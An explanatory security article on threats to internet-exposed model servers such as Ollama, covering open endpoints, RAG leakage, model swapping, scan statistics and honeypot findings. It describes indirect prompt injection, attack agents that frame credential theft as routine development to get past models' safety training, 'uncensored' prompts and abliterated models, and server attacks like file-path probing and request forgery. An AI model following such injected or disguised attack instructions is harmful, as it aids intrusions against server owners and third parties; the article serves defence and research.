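# Threats to model servers exposed on the internet: hijacked compute, leaking retrieval systems, model theft and malicious model files

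## What a model server lets a caller do

A model server is software that loads an artificial intelligence model and answers requests to it over a network. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own servers and sell access to them. Anyone with suitable hardware can also run one, because many developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), a study of attacks on decoy servers, attributes the growth of self-hosting to lower operating costs and a wish for privacy and control.

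An open server is one that anyone on the internet can use without proving who they are. Visitors may run their own work on the owner's hardware, read documents the owner has connected to the model, copy the model, or make the server load a harmful file. Most of this requires no break-in, because visitors use the same operations the software offers its owner. Ollama, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own machine, is a good example.

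### One request, from the network to the model and back

Suppose a program asks an Ollama server why the sky is blue. The program connects to the server's network address on port 11434, the numbered channel Ollama uses by default. It sends a short message to the endpoint for generating text (an endpoint is an address on the server that performs one operation). The message contains the name of a model and the question, or prompt. If the model's weights are not yet in memory, the server loads them from disk. It then inserts the prompt into a template, the arrangement of markers and wording the model was trained on, and runs the model, a step called inference. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The server sends each piece back as it appears and ends with some statistics.

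Ollama's API reference lists the statistics for this question. Loading the model took 6.3 seconds, processing the 26 tokens of the prompt took 0.13 seconds, and writing 259 tokens of answer took 4.2 seconds, or about 61 tokens a second. The times would differ on another machine, but the caller would still send only one line of text while the owner's processor and memory did the work. The caller can also keep that memory occupied. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, a model stays loaded for five minutes after use unless the caller sets a different period, and the caller can keep it loaded indefinitely. By default each model handles one request at a time while up to 512 others wait, so the owner's requests may have to wait behind those of strangers.

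A commercial provider checks a key before it runs anything. The key is a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. Ollama's local interface has no such check, and Ollama documents this. Some client programs won't start without a key, so Ollama supplies them with a dummy value, commented "required but ignored". Elzer and colleagues note that the missing check still has its own entry, CVE-2025-63389, in the public catalogue of software flaws.

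### The operations, group by group

Several operations only describe the server. One returns the software version, from which a caller can work out which published flaws may still be present. Another lists the models and, according to Ollama's *List models*, gives each one's name, size, date of last change, file format, number of parameters and digest (a fingerprint computed from the contents). The "show" operation, described in Ollama's *Show model details*, adds the licence, settings, prompt template and capabilities. A stranger looking for free computing power can use these details to see which models are available. A model's name alone can also identify whoever is hosting it, as Cisco researchers found with some customised models when they surveyed open Ollama servers.

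The generation and chat functions let a caller run the model. The caller can also replace the template and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. The owner therefore cannot rely on instructions written into the model to restrain a stranger. Security researchers call the unauthorised use of someone else's language model LLMjacking, whether through an open server or with a stolen key.

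Strangers' requests can cost the owner more than electricity. Ollama also runs larger models on its cloud service, and a local server can pass requests on to it. Once the owner has signed in, the local server authenticates those requests automatically, whoever sent them, so the sender neither sees nor needs a key. A stranger could use the owner's account in this way without exploiting any flaw, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often carry strangers' traces"), a German guide to checking and securing such servers. Owners who use only local models can switch the cloud features off with one setting.

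The embedding operation turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. By itself, it gives a caller little more than computing time. It matters more as a sign that the owner may also run a system that searches private documents, since such systems use embeddings.

"Pull" and "push" move models between the server and a registry, a store from which others can download them. Ollama's *Pull a model* describes a request that requires only the model's name and has an option to allow insecure connections. The name can include the address of the store, and Cornelißen reports open servers whose lists contained models fetched from bare internet addresses. Whoever controls such an address learns from the download that the server accepts commands from strangers and can make outward connections. An owner can block this by allowing outgoing traffic only to the registries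 the server needs.

Push uploads a model from the server to a registry, and Ollama describes the same option for insecure connections as it does for pull. If a server holds only public models, there is nothing to steal, because anyone can download the same weights elsewhere. But if a company has trained a model further on its own data, a caller could use push to send that model outside the company. Publishing on Ollama's own registry requires a signed-in account.

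A caller can use "create" to make a new model from an existing one or from uploaded files. In Ollama, the caller can also attach a template, a system prompt, settings and a message history. "Copy" gives a model a second name, and "delete" requires only the model's name, according to Ollama's reference. A caller could therefore delete the owner's model and create an altered one under the same name. Programs that request the model by name would keep running, but with the altered model. Even without tampering, a model's name is weak evidence of what it contains. Ollama suggests copying a model to a name such as "claude-3-5-sonnet" so that tools built for Anthropic's models will find a model under the name they expect.

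The files people download matter as well as the servers they host, because a model file can contain more than numbers. GGUF, a common format for models on personal machines, can include a chat template written in a small templating language, and the server follows that template each time it prepares a prompt. Whoever publishes the file can therefore influence the text the model receives. GGUF and safetensors, another format, were designed to hold only data, whereas pickle, an older Python format, can run code when a program loads it.

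### How a server becomes reachable

By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so only programs on the same machine can reach it. Changing one setting to 0.0.0.0 makes the server accept connections on all the machine's IPv4 addresses. If one of those addresses is public and no firewall blocks the connection, the server is reachable from the internet. People have legitimate reasons to make this change, such as using a desktop's graphics card from a laptop.

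Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, a design for decoy AI services, argue that exposure results mainly from how AI serving software is designed, rather than from carelessness. Developers write the software for a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one, so exposure is predictable when the operator does not. They also call network-wide listening Ollama's recommended way of deploying the software, which is too strong. Ollama gives the setting in answer to a question about how to expose the server on a network, but does not advise doing so. However, the answer does not mention adding a login, so someone who follows it exactly on a rented server with a public address will have an open server.

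Docker, a widely used program that runs software in isolated packages called containers, can also expose a model server. A container has a private network, so the owner must "publish" a port, which tells Docker to pass traffic from the host machine into the container. Ollama's Docker example publishes port 11434 without naming an address, so Docker accepts connections from outside the host. On Linux, blocking the port in ufw, a common firewall tool, has no effect because Docker routes the traffic around it, so the owner may wrongly believe the server is protected. Cornelißen, drawing on Docker's documentation, recommends publishing the port only on 127.0.0.1. Docker versions before 28.0.0 also need an update, because other machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published that way.

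Proxies and tunnels are easier to overlook. They forward outside requests to the server even when it listens only to its own machine, so an owner who checks the listening address will find it correct even if strangers are using the model. Ollama's published examples for the web server Nginx and the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel do not include a login, so the owner has to add one. Cornelißen recommends using a private network, a VPN (an encrypted connection into such a network) or a proxy with a login and encryption, and testing whether the server answers from a different network, such as a phone's connection.

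Once a server is reachable, a stranger needs hardly any special knowledge to use it. Many model servers accept OpenAI's format for chat requests, including Ollama, which also has its own format. Modular's *OpenAI-compatible API*, a page in the software company's handbook, shows that a programmer can keep an existing client program and change the address it points to. An attacker can likewise write one tool and use it against servers running quite different products.

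Cisco reports that 88.89% of the endpoints it found followed OpenAI's API structure, and warns that attackers could use this structure to automate attacks. But Cisco analyzed only Ollama servers, which support the structure by default, so the figure is less informative than it looks. The shared format also covers only the use of a model. Pulling, creating and deleting models go through Ollama's own endpoints, so a tool that manages other people's servers still needs code for each product.

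### Where the private documents are

A language model has no information about a company's internal files unless someone supplies them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. For example, a small firm might use RAG to let its staff ask questions about the office handbook.

1. **Split.** A program cuts the handbook into short passages. One says that staff may carry five days of leave into the next year; another gives the alarm code for the storeroom.
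2. **Embed.** An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers. Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose there are two, and that the leave passage becomes (0.9, 0.1) and the alarm passage (0.1, 0.9). The program stores both, with their texts, in a vector database, which is built to find the nearest matches.
3. **Retrieve.** An employee asks, "Can I keep my unused holiday?" The same embedding model turns the question into (0.8, 0.2). The database compares directions by cosine similarity: multiply the two lists number by number, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists. The leave passage scores 0.99 and the alarm passage 0.35, so the database returns the leave passage.
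4. **Answer.** The program pastes that passage into the prompt beside the question, and the language model writes a reply from it.

The arithmetic in the third step doesn't take into account who is asking, so unless the system checks permissions separately, a question about the storeroom alarm would fetch the alarm code as readily for a stranger as for an employee. In the fourth step, the model receives the passage and the question as one stretch of text, and it may follow any instructions the passage contains. Hiding instructions in material that the model will read is called indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types them.

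A model server such as Ollama does the embedding and writes the answer. The documents sit in the vector database, which is usually a separate program, so an open Ollama server does not by itself expose them, but it does give an attacker a hint about where to look. Cornelißen reports that the security firm Rapid7 suspects many open servers with embedding models are connected to RAG systems with internal documents, though this is a guess based on lists of models. The database itself may also be open. Hammouchi and Lenzini included an imitation of Qdrant, a vector database, among their decoys to record visitors who list its collections, extract data or write poisoned entries into it.

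### Three attackers

Hammouchi and Lenzini sort attackers into five classes by sophistication, from scanners that try every address to automated agents that maintain a session over many steps. Sorting them by the access they already have is more useful to an owner deciding what to defend.

Some attackers' only access to the server is through an open port. Closing the port shuts them out, and so does requiring a login, unless the login has a flaw.

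A firewall doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen key, because the service is meant to be reachable from the internet and the attacker's requests look like a customer's. The owner must notice the unusual use and revoke the key. Keys for Ollama's cloud service never expire, so a leaked one works until someone revokes it. The danger is greater with a gateway, a server that forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys to all of them.

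Some attackers don't need to connect to the victim. They upload a model to a public registry, or send an email that a company's RAG system will index, and wait for the victim's software to fetch it. Closed ports and well-protected keys don't stop them, so the owner has to check where files come from and limit what a model can do with the text it reads. Decoy servers also miss these attackers because they record only those who connect.

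Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can make it pull a file of their choosing, so an attacker need not wait for the owner to download a malicious one. If the owner has signed in, the caller can also draw on the owner's account without a key. The table shows how each operation contributes to the four threats.

| Operation | Hijacked compute | Leaking documents | Model theft | Malicious model files |
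|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version, list, show | Reveals which models are worth using | Embedding models hint at a RAG system | Reveals custom models | Version hints at unrepaired flaws |
| Generate, chat | Runs the model at the owner's expense, locally or in the cloud | Leaks passages if an application adds them to the prompt | Supplies answers for imitating the model | Runs a planted model |
| Embed | Uses the owner's hardware | Produces embeddings for searching a database the caller can reach | Supplies outputs for imitating the embedding model | None |
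| Pull | Adds a model the caller wants to run | None | None | Brings in a file from an address the caller chooses |
| Push | Uses the owner's bandwidth | None | Sends weights to a registry | None |
| Create, copy | Saves a version set up for the caller's purposes | None | Can rename a model before a push | Builds a model from uploaded files or adds hidden instructions |
| Delete | None | None | None | Frees a trusted name for a substitute |

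## How many open model servers the scans found

On 10 November 2026, the security firm Rapid7 scanned the internet and found 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the model list contained names suggesting that strangers had acted on the server. Cornelißen reports that Germany had the most open servers (1,306), followed by China (1,130) and the United States (1,097).

Rapid7 used the lists of models that the servers return to anyone who requests them. These lists include both the owner's models and any that strangers have pulled or created, so they are also a partial record of what strangers have done on the servers.

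### Strangers' names in the model lists

The most common trace, found on 3,091 servers, was a marker model with a name such as "zzvitals-beacon" or "verif_sys", which sometimes included the server's own address. Models fetched from a bare IP address appeared on 1,817 servers, some of which also had a marker, and models from free tunnels or throwaway registries appeared on 1,721. *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*, from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes how attackers use such downloads to check that a server responds.

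The list on 1,190 servers included all three of "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus". OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of these commercial models, so Rapid7 presumes that someone renamed small models. On 55 servers, the list included names containing encoded file paths, which pointed to password files, environment variables, Amazon cloud settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key.

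These five counts add up to 7,874, so the marked servers averaged nearly two kinds of trace each. A stranger who pulls a marker from a bare address leaves two kinds at once, so this average doesn't imply two attackers per server. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November.

A name is weak evidence of what happened because it doesn't identify who added the model. An owner or a colleague may have added it during a test. The file paths resemble attempts to exploit Probllama, a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, an Italian news summary, adds that the survey did not establish whether any exploit or theft succeeded. The 54.8% could also be too low, since strangers can delete their entries, and the simplest kind of hijacking, running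 the owner's models, adds nothing to the list.

About 79% of the servers (some 6,060) listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's cloud service. If a server's owner has signed in to that service, strangers can use these models at the owner's expense. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it could not tell how many owners had signed in, and it found no successful abuse. About 28% of the servers (some 2,150) listed embedding models, which may indicate a document search system.

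Owners can make the same check by comparing the server's model list with the models their team installed. If nobody can explain an entry, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised. Cornelißen recommends disconnecting it and saving the model list, logs and if possible the disk before deleting anything. The owner should then replace every password and key the server could read, revoke the server's Ollama key and rebuild the server from scratch. Deleting the strange model is not enough, because whoever added it may have changed something else.

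### 175,108 hosts in 293 days

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, almost 23 times Rapid7's figure. Its report, *Silent Brothers*, covers 7.23 million observations made over 293 days with Censys, a company that continuously scans the public internet. Some 36% of hosts appeared only once, while 13% appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of all observations. SentinelLABS calls this 13%, about 23,000 hosts, a persistent core.

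About 5,000 hosts combined high capability with 87% average uptime, and these would be the most useful to someone looking for free computing power. Most hosts offered modest models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 48% of hosts used the same compressed format, which stores each weight in roughly four bits. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families by every counting method SentinelLABS used. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how the shared format or one of these families handles text could affect a large share of hosts at once, though it identifies no such flaw.

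More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which means that the model can generate requests for actions such as a search or a file operation. In Ollama, the advertised capability belongs to the model. The calling program sends descriptions of its tools with each request and carries out any requested action. A stranger who finds such a server can therefore use the model with their own tools, but would need access to an application that connects the model to the owner's tools to reach those. SentinelLABS reads advertised tool calling as a sign that systems are connected to outside software, which is a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports. It rates open servers with tools as the most severe risk it found.

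SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" system prompts, which tell the model to drop its safeguards. It could count only the prompts that servers disclosed, so the true number is probably higher. The owner's choice of prompt matters little, though, because any caller can replace it.

### From a cumulative total to one day

The 175,108 hosts were not all online at the same time. SentinelLABS gives no figure for a typical day, but it recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days. If the scanners checked once a day and recorded each reachable host once, they found an average of about 24,700 hosts a day, or about a seventh of the cumulative total. The table groups the hosts by how often they appeared.

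| Times seen in 293 days | Hosts in the cumulative total | Observations | Average hosts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 63,000 (36%) | 63,000 | 215 |
| 2 to 100 | 89,300 (51%) | 1.67 million | 5,700 |
| More than 100 | 22,800 (13%) | 5.49 million | 18,800 |
| All | 175,108 | 7.23 million | 24,700 |

The 63,000 hosts that appeared once make up more than a third of the cumulative total but less than 1% of a typical day's count. This result doesn't depend much on the scans being daily. Hosts in the most frequently observed group averaged 241 observations each. If each round of scanning recorded a host at most once, there were at least 241 rounds, and an average round found at most 30,000 hosts.

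Some of the hosts seen once may be the same machine. Scanners usually identify a machine by its internet address, and many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time. With weekly changes, one desktop computer running Ollama could appear under 42 addresses in 293 days, although a one-day scan would count it once. SentinelLABS does not estimate how often this happened, but by one of its classifications, 56% of the hosts were on telecom companies' networks, which include those of home internet providers.

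Decoy servers, or honeypots, inflate the numbers too. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 that imitate Ollama and two other products. A scanner that only reads model lists would count a convincing decoy as a real server. According to Ransomfeed, Rapid7 warned that exposure statistics should leave out likely decoys. Any that remain could raise both the total and the share of servers with traces left by strangers, since their operators want strangers to interact with them.

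Even 24,700 is well above Rapid7's 7,675. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), from LeakIX, a service that searches for exposed systems, counted 12,269 instances without a login in February 2026. The three numbers don't establish a decline, because the teams used different scanners and different rules for what to include.

### What each scan counted

Hou, Han and colleagues (2026) found the largest total, 320,102 services from 15 software products, in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched the index of FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, using features such as page titles and default ports. An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), breaks the total down as of 20 April 2025. Ollama accounted for 155,423 services and vLLM, another model server, for 6,077. Web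 interfaces and developer tools made up 46% of the total, including 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are general programming tools that people often use without a language model.

The 320,102 services were reachable, but not necessarily open to use. Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login to a sample from each product, choosing sample sizes for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence. For a group as large as Ollama's, that requires about 380 servers. Ollama servers answered more than 35% of the requests, while the web interfaces Open WebUI and Gradio answered fewer than 0.1%. The 35% is a share of requests across many operations, so multiplying it by Ollama's total of 155,423 would not give the number of open servers.

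Censys's count of AI-related software is similarly broad. It rose 63%, from 164,088 servers in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026). But 113,926 of the July servers ran n8n, which automates tasks between programs and can call a model but is not a model server. Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and found a login at the web-protocol level on only 2%, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). Some applications have their own login page instead, so the other 98% were not necessarily open. An estimate of more than 300,000 Ollama servers also circulated when a flaw was announced in May 2026, as in ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

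Cisco was one of two teams that checked whether Ollama servers had a model ready to answer. In 2025 it found 1,139 servers through Shodan, a search engine for connected systems, and 214 of them (19%) were hosting models that answered. The rest had no model available, but strangers could still upload one, as the networking company Tailscale notes in its account of the study.

The security firm Intruder later sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 1,652 (31%) replied. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, compares this with Cisco's result and concludes that the problem is growing. The comparison doesn't support that, because Cisco's total included servers without models, which Intruder's test excluded. The samples also differed because Intruder searched public logs of website certificates for AI-related names, which misses servers known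 only by an IP address.

Marr treats the 31% as the share without a login, but the true share is probably higher. A server that lists its models for a stranger has already answered one request without a login. It may then fail to answer "Hello" for other reasons, such as a model too large for the machine's memory or a reply that takes too long. A server that doesn't reply in this test may therefore still be unprotected.

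| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | Services from 15 products in a search engine's index | 320,102, including 155,423 Ollama |
| Cisco | 2025 | Ollama servers found through a search engine | 1,139, of which 214 answered |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Over 293 days | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
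| Intruder, reported by Marr | After September 2025 | Ollama servers with AI-related names and a listed model | Over 5,200, of which 1,652 answered |
| Censys, reported by Hinton | July 2026 | Servers exposing AI-related software | 267,915 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

### The case for a login by default

Intruder's results for other products suggest that whether a server requires a login depends as much on the software as on the owner. Of the more than 12,000 Open WebUI installations it found, only 24 (about 0.2%) had no login. Hou and colleagues found a similar contrast between Open WebUI and Ollama using a different method. Open WebUI asks users to create an account during setup, while Ollama leaves owners to add a login themselves.

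LeakIX argues that Ollama's developers should build in a login. Users have asked for one since October 2023, and contributors have submitted working code, but the developers declined it. They say people need different kinds of login, so Ollama should concentrate on running models and leave access control to a proxy in front of it. LeakIX agrees that proxies work, but says too few people set them up. It points to MongoDB, a database that once shipped without a login and accepted connections from any network. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB's developers later changed the defaults.

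The comparison is not exact, since Ollama by default accepts connections only from its own machine. Changing a setting removes that protection, and LeakIX notes that Ollama gives no warning when this happens. Since 2016, Redis, another database, has refused outside connections until the owner explicitly allows them. A similar rule in Ollama would not affect people who use it on a single machine, but it would not help owners who allow outside connections without setting a password.

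### Owners, data and harm

An internet address usually identifies a network company, and only that company can say which customer is using it. Hou and colleagues traced 88,257 services to Amazon, which rents computers to many other organisations. LeakIX concludes that the open servers it found are cloud deployments rather than hobbyists' machines at home, but the four hosting companies it lists as having the most account for only a third of its 12,269 servers. SentinelLABS grouped networks by broad type and found that large cloud companies and telecom or home networks each had 32% of hosts. It could not classify 16%. The type of network matters because a cloud company can warn its customer or shut the machine down, while a researcher who finds a server on a home connection often has nobody to contact.

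Scans also can't show what data lies behind a server. Some of the replies Intruder received to "Hello" came from assistants for health problems or for managing cloud systems. The researchers stopped there for ethical reasons, so they did not learn whether a stranger could have reached patients' records or company systems. LeakIX reports finding proprietary models, but a model's name doesn't show how much its owner would lose if someone copied it.

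The servers' hardware is also uncertain. A server's list of models can include ones that run in the cloud, so a listed model's number format may not show what chips the owner's machine has. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, relied on these formats when it inferred that expensive data-centre chips were exposed. In its sample of 254 open servers in the European Union, it found some models in formats that it associates with such chips.

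It is even harder to tell from outside whether strangers caused harm. The closest evidence from these scans is Rapid7's traces, which record changes to a list of models. The prompts that strangers sent, the answers they received and the cost to the owner would appear only in records kept on the server or by the cloud service. LeakIX says that Ollama does not log requests by default and advises owners to keep a log on the proxy. Without that log, an owner who finds an unfamiliar model may not be able to learn what else the visitor did.

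## What strangers did to decoy model servers

Researchers learn what visitors do with an open server by setting up decoys and recording every request. A decoy has no legitimate users, so every request is uninvited, although some senders are harmless.

Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, ran four decoys from 29 June to 20 September 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Of these, 79.36% were only for information about the server or its models. Another 56,063 (19%) were for inference, mostly with short test prompts, and 3,983 (1.4%) were attempts to change the server's models.

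### Four decoys with no model

The team's software, Ollure, imitates Ollama without running a model. The team ran a simple decoy and a more realistic one on rented cloud machines in Frankfurt, and another such pair on the university's network. The simple version always listed the same models and gave a fixed reply to prompts. The realistic version kept track of each visitor, so its list of models changed in response to the visitor's commands. It could also do basic sums and repeat words on request.

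An instant answer would reveal a decoy, so Ollure waits about as long as a real server would. It takes two to three seconds to answer a prompt, and almost a minute longer if the visitor names a model that is not in memory. A simulated download of a model with eight billion parameters takes 512 seconds.

The simple decoys received 203,303 requests and the realistic ones 87,584, though about 1,800 addresses contacted each kind. Elzer and colleagues associate the simple version with long runs of automated retries. A few senders had a large effect on these totals. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, 22% of the study's total, while a typical address sent two or three.

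### Sums, greetings and riddles

More than half of the prompts were arithmetic questions such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?" In others, senders asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a string of letters, say hello or give its name. A program can check many of these answers, so the sender learns whether a real model is present and roughly how capable it is. Senders rarely asked for useful work. Only 51 prompts were requests for computer code, and 19 were requests for harmful content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

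The low number of harmful requests is weak evidence about what the visitors intended, because someone who tests a server and gets a canned reply has little reason to continue. Some visitors also wanted models with fewer restrictions. They sent 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered to stop them refusing requests.

Elzer and colleagues also found 172 system prompts that told the model to pose as Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, both more capable models. They do not establish why. One possible reason is to sell access to a small model by passing it off as a better one. The security company Pillar Security has studied this trade with its own decoys.

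Lenhard reports a similar pattern from 14 decoys that Vectoral, a fraud-detection company, launched in late October 2026. The decoys imitated Ollama, vLLM and the gateway software LiteLLM, and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The most common test was a riddle about how many sheep remain in a barn, with new numbers each time so that a prewritten answer would be wrong. Model lists, version checks and other inventory requests made up 76.5% of the traffic, close to the Danish figure.

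About 6% of the addresses that reached Vectoral's decoys sent a request to generate output, compared with at least 36% in the Danish study. The published totals don't fully explain the gap, but two differences may contribute. Vectoral's decoys imitated more products, and its inventory category includes health checks, which scanners that aren't looking for AI servers may also send.

Many visitors to a model server are looking for something other than a model. Of the requests to Vectoral's decoys, 7.5% were for passwords, keys and configuration files, and 6.4% were attacks on software that the decoys did not run, such as the website program WordPress. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another decoy that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, only 23% of them related to AI.

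### Attempts to take over the server

Few visitors tried to change models on the Danish decoys. All but 151 of the attempts were download requests, which came from just 45 addresses. Most of these requests named a model that did not exist, probably to check whether the server would accept the command.

In 55 download requests, visitors replaced the model's name with the path to a file, such as the machine's password list, cloud credentials or private login keys. They also did this in upload requests, where a flaw in Ollama (CVE-2024-39722) can reveal which files exist on the machine. Vectoral's decoys received about 40 requests to create a model "from" a system file. Installing updates protects against the published flaws, and running the server under an account with few permissions limits what it can read if another flaw appears.

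Other requests tried to make the server contact an address the visitor chose, an attack called server-side request forgery. A server inside a company's network can often reach machines that outsiders cannot. Ten download requests in the Danish study contained internal addresses, including the address of the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Most of the outside addresses belonged to callback services, which record who connects so the sender can see whether the attack works.

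GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded a campaign of this kind between October 2025 and January 2026. The attacks came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests shared software. GreyNoise thought the senders were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes similar requests sent in spring 2026 to decoys belonging to Zenity, an AI security company. GreyNoise advises owners to limit downloads to trusted registries and block outgoing connections to callback services.

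Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's processor to earn money for the attacker. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, captured one attempt on its own decoy. The visitor sent a command through the server's model-creation operation to download and run an installer. Akamai found that the installer would have added a miner combined with a backdoor, which lets the attacker run further commands. The miner uses at most half the processor, disguises itself as part of the operating system and restarts every 15 minutes if it stops. It communicates through a peer-to-peer network, so defenders cannot cut it off by blocking a single address.

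Akamai does not name a flaw that would make Ollama run the installer, so the capture is better evidence of what the attacker wanted than of how often the method works. If the program has run on a machine, Akamai advises disconnecting the machine, looking for scheduled tasks that restart the miner, and blocking unexpected outgoing traffic.

A few visitors tried to plant altered models. Twenty-nine requests to the Danish decoys gave a new model the name of a well-known one. Another 27 inserted a message from supposed security experts who said they had broken in and asked for a Bitcoin donation. Five created a character called Drakonchik, with instructions to recruit students and researchers for a supposed AI consortium.

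Lenhard considers model swapping the most novel attack on Vectoral's decoys. An attacker who controls a model's replies also controls its tool calls, and could use those calls to compromise users' computers. An owner can detect a swap by recording each model's digest and checking that it hasn't changed.

The Danish decoys recorded no clear attempt to steal a model. Nobody used the copy operation, and none of the 24 upload requests named a standard model from the list. But the decoys offered only public models, so a thief had no reason to steal them.

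### Planning attacks with a stranger's model

In summer 2026, a decoy belonging to the security company Symantec received the complete instructions of an attack agent. An agent is a program that gives a model a goal and a list of tools, runs the tool the model chooses, and returns the result so the model can choose the next step. This agent's operators wanted a stranger's model to plan the attacks while their own software carried them out against other victims.

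*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the request described about 74 tools for scanning the internet, exploiting web software, copying databases and controlling a network of hijacked computers. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. They described reading passwords and keys as ordinary software development to get past the safety training of commercial models. A day later, a different address sent the decoy a request to decode and run a script that installed a miner, apparently on camera servers.

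*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the decoy ran none of the tools. The 100,000 steps are therefore a limit in the instructions rather than a count of attacks, and the capture does not show whether the agent has succeeded anywhere else. Symantec's researchers found no new techniques, but they think combining existing ones in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs.

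Sysdig, another security company, had observed a similar tool on an open Ollama server on 12 and 14 June. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the tool divided an attack into stages. The model identified the target's software, matched it to known flaws, wrote a test attack and searched captured files for passwords. In one version, a separate program checked whether each attack had worked, so the tool did not depend on the model's judgement.

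During the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the operator added stages and rewrote others. All the targets were on private networks. They included invented practice applications and an address range that HackTheBox, a training service for security testers, uses for its exercises. Clark concludes that the tool was still under development and leaves open whether its purpose was legitimate, though using the server without permission was not. Symantec's agent, in contrast, had instructions to search the internet for victims.

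Operators were already using strangers' models this way in March 2026, when Zenity Labs recorded three cases. One operator sent a 140,000-character prompt for Strix, a security-testing agent, with a real French auction site as the target. Zenity says it blocked the attempt before it was complete. Another sent descriptions of 150 tools from the attack framework HexStrike AI but named no target. The third connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with instructions for reverse-engineering websites. The operators needed little programming because they were pointing existing software at a different model server.

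Elzer and colleagues found no attacks on third parties through their decoys. A few visitors offered the model tools for tasks such as checking the weather or reading files, perhaps to see whether it could work as an agent.

The owner of a hijacked server may notice only that the processor is busy, because the scanning and break-ins run from the attacker's machines. But an agent usually sends its full instructions with every request, which makes its requests easy to recognise in a log. Zenity Labs suggests looking for unusually large requests, long lists of tools and requests for models the server does not have. These checks help only if somebody reads the log, and Clark points out that an owner who does not know a server is open is unlikely to be watching it. Requiring a login prevents this use unless the attacker has a working key.

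### Why adding the totals is misleading

The studies count different things. Ollure records individual calls to Ollama's interface, Vectoral's total includes attacks on unrelated software, and GreyNoise counts "attack sessions". A few senders account for much of the traffic.

GreyNoise counted 91,403 sessions, of which 80,469 came from two addresses over eleven days. Those addresses tested more than 73 models with prompts such as "hi" and a question about the number of US states. Zenity Labs counted about 60,000 requests that checked whether a server was working. Two addresses sent about 44,000 one-word greetings. Zenity probably included these in the 60,000, in which case they made up nearly three quarters of those requests.

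| Who counted | When | Total | Effect of a few senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Two addresses produced 88% |
| Zenity Labs | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 checks for a working server and 31,000 requests for model lists | Two addresses sent about 44,000 greetings |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | Five networks sent 61% |
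| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September 2026 | 290,887 requests | One address sent 22% to a single decoy |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests | One client sent the same sum 6,408 times |

The number of requests varied almost eightfold, from 20,465 to 156,169, even among the four Danish decoys, which ran closely related software for the same 84 days. The number of addresses varied only twofold, from 717 to 1,423, so it is a steadier measure of interest.

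Adding up addresses would still not give the number of attackers. About 35% of the addresses in the Danish study contacted more than one of its decoys, and some probably reached other companies' decoys too. One operator can also use several addresses. Clark, for example, attributes sessions from four home internet addresses to the same person or group.

### Researchers among the attackers

A decoy's log rarely shows why someone sent a request. Shodan, Censys and security researchers also contact open servers, and Intruder's "Hello" test looked just like the greetings that Zenity classifies as reconnaissance.

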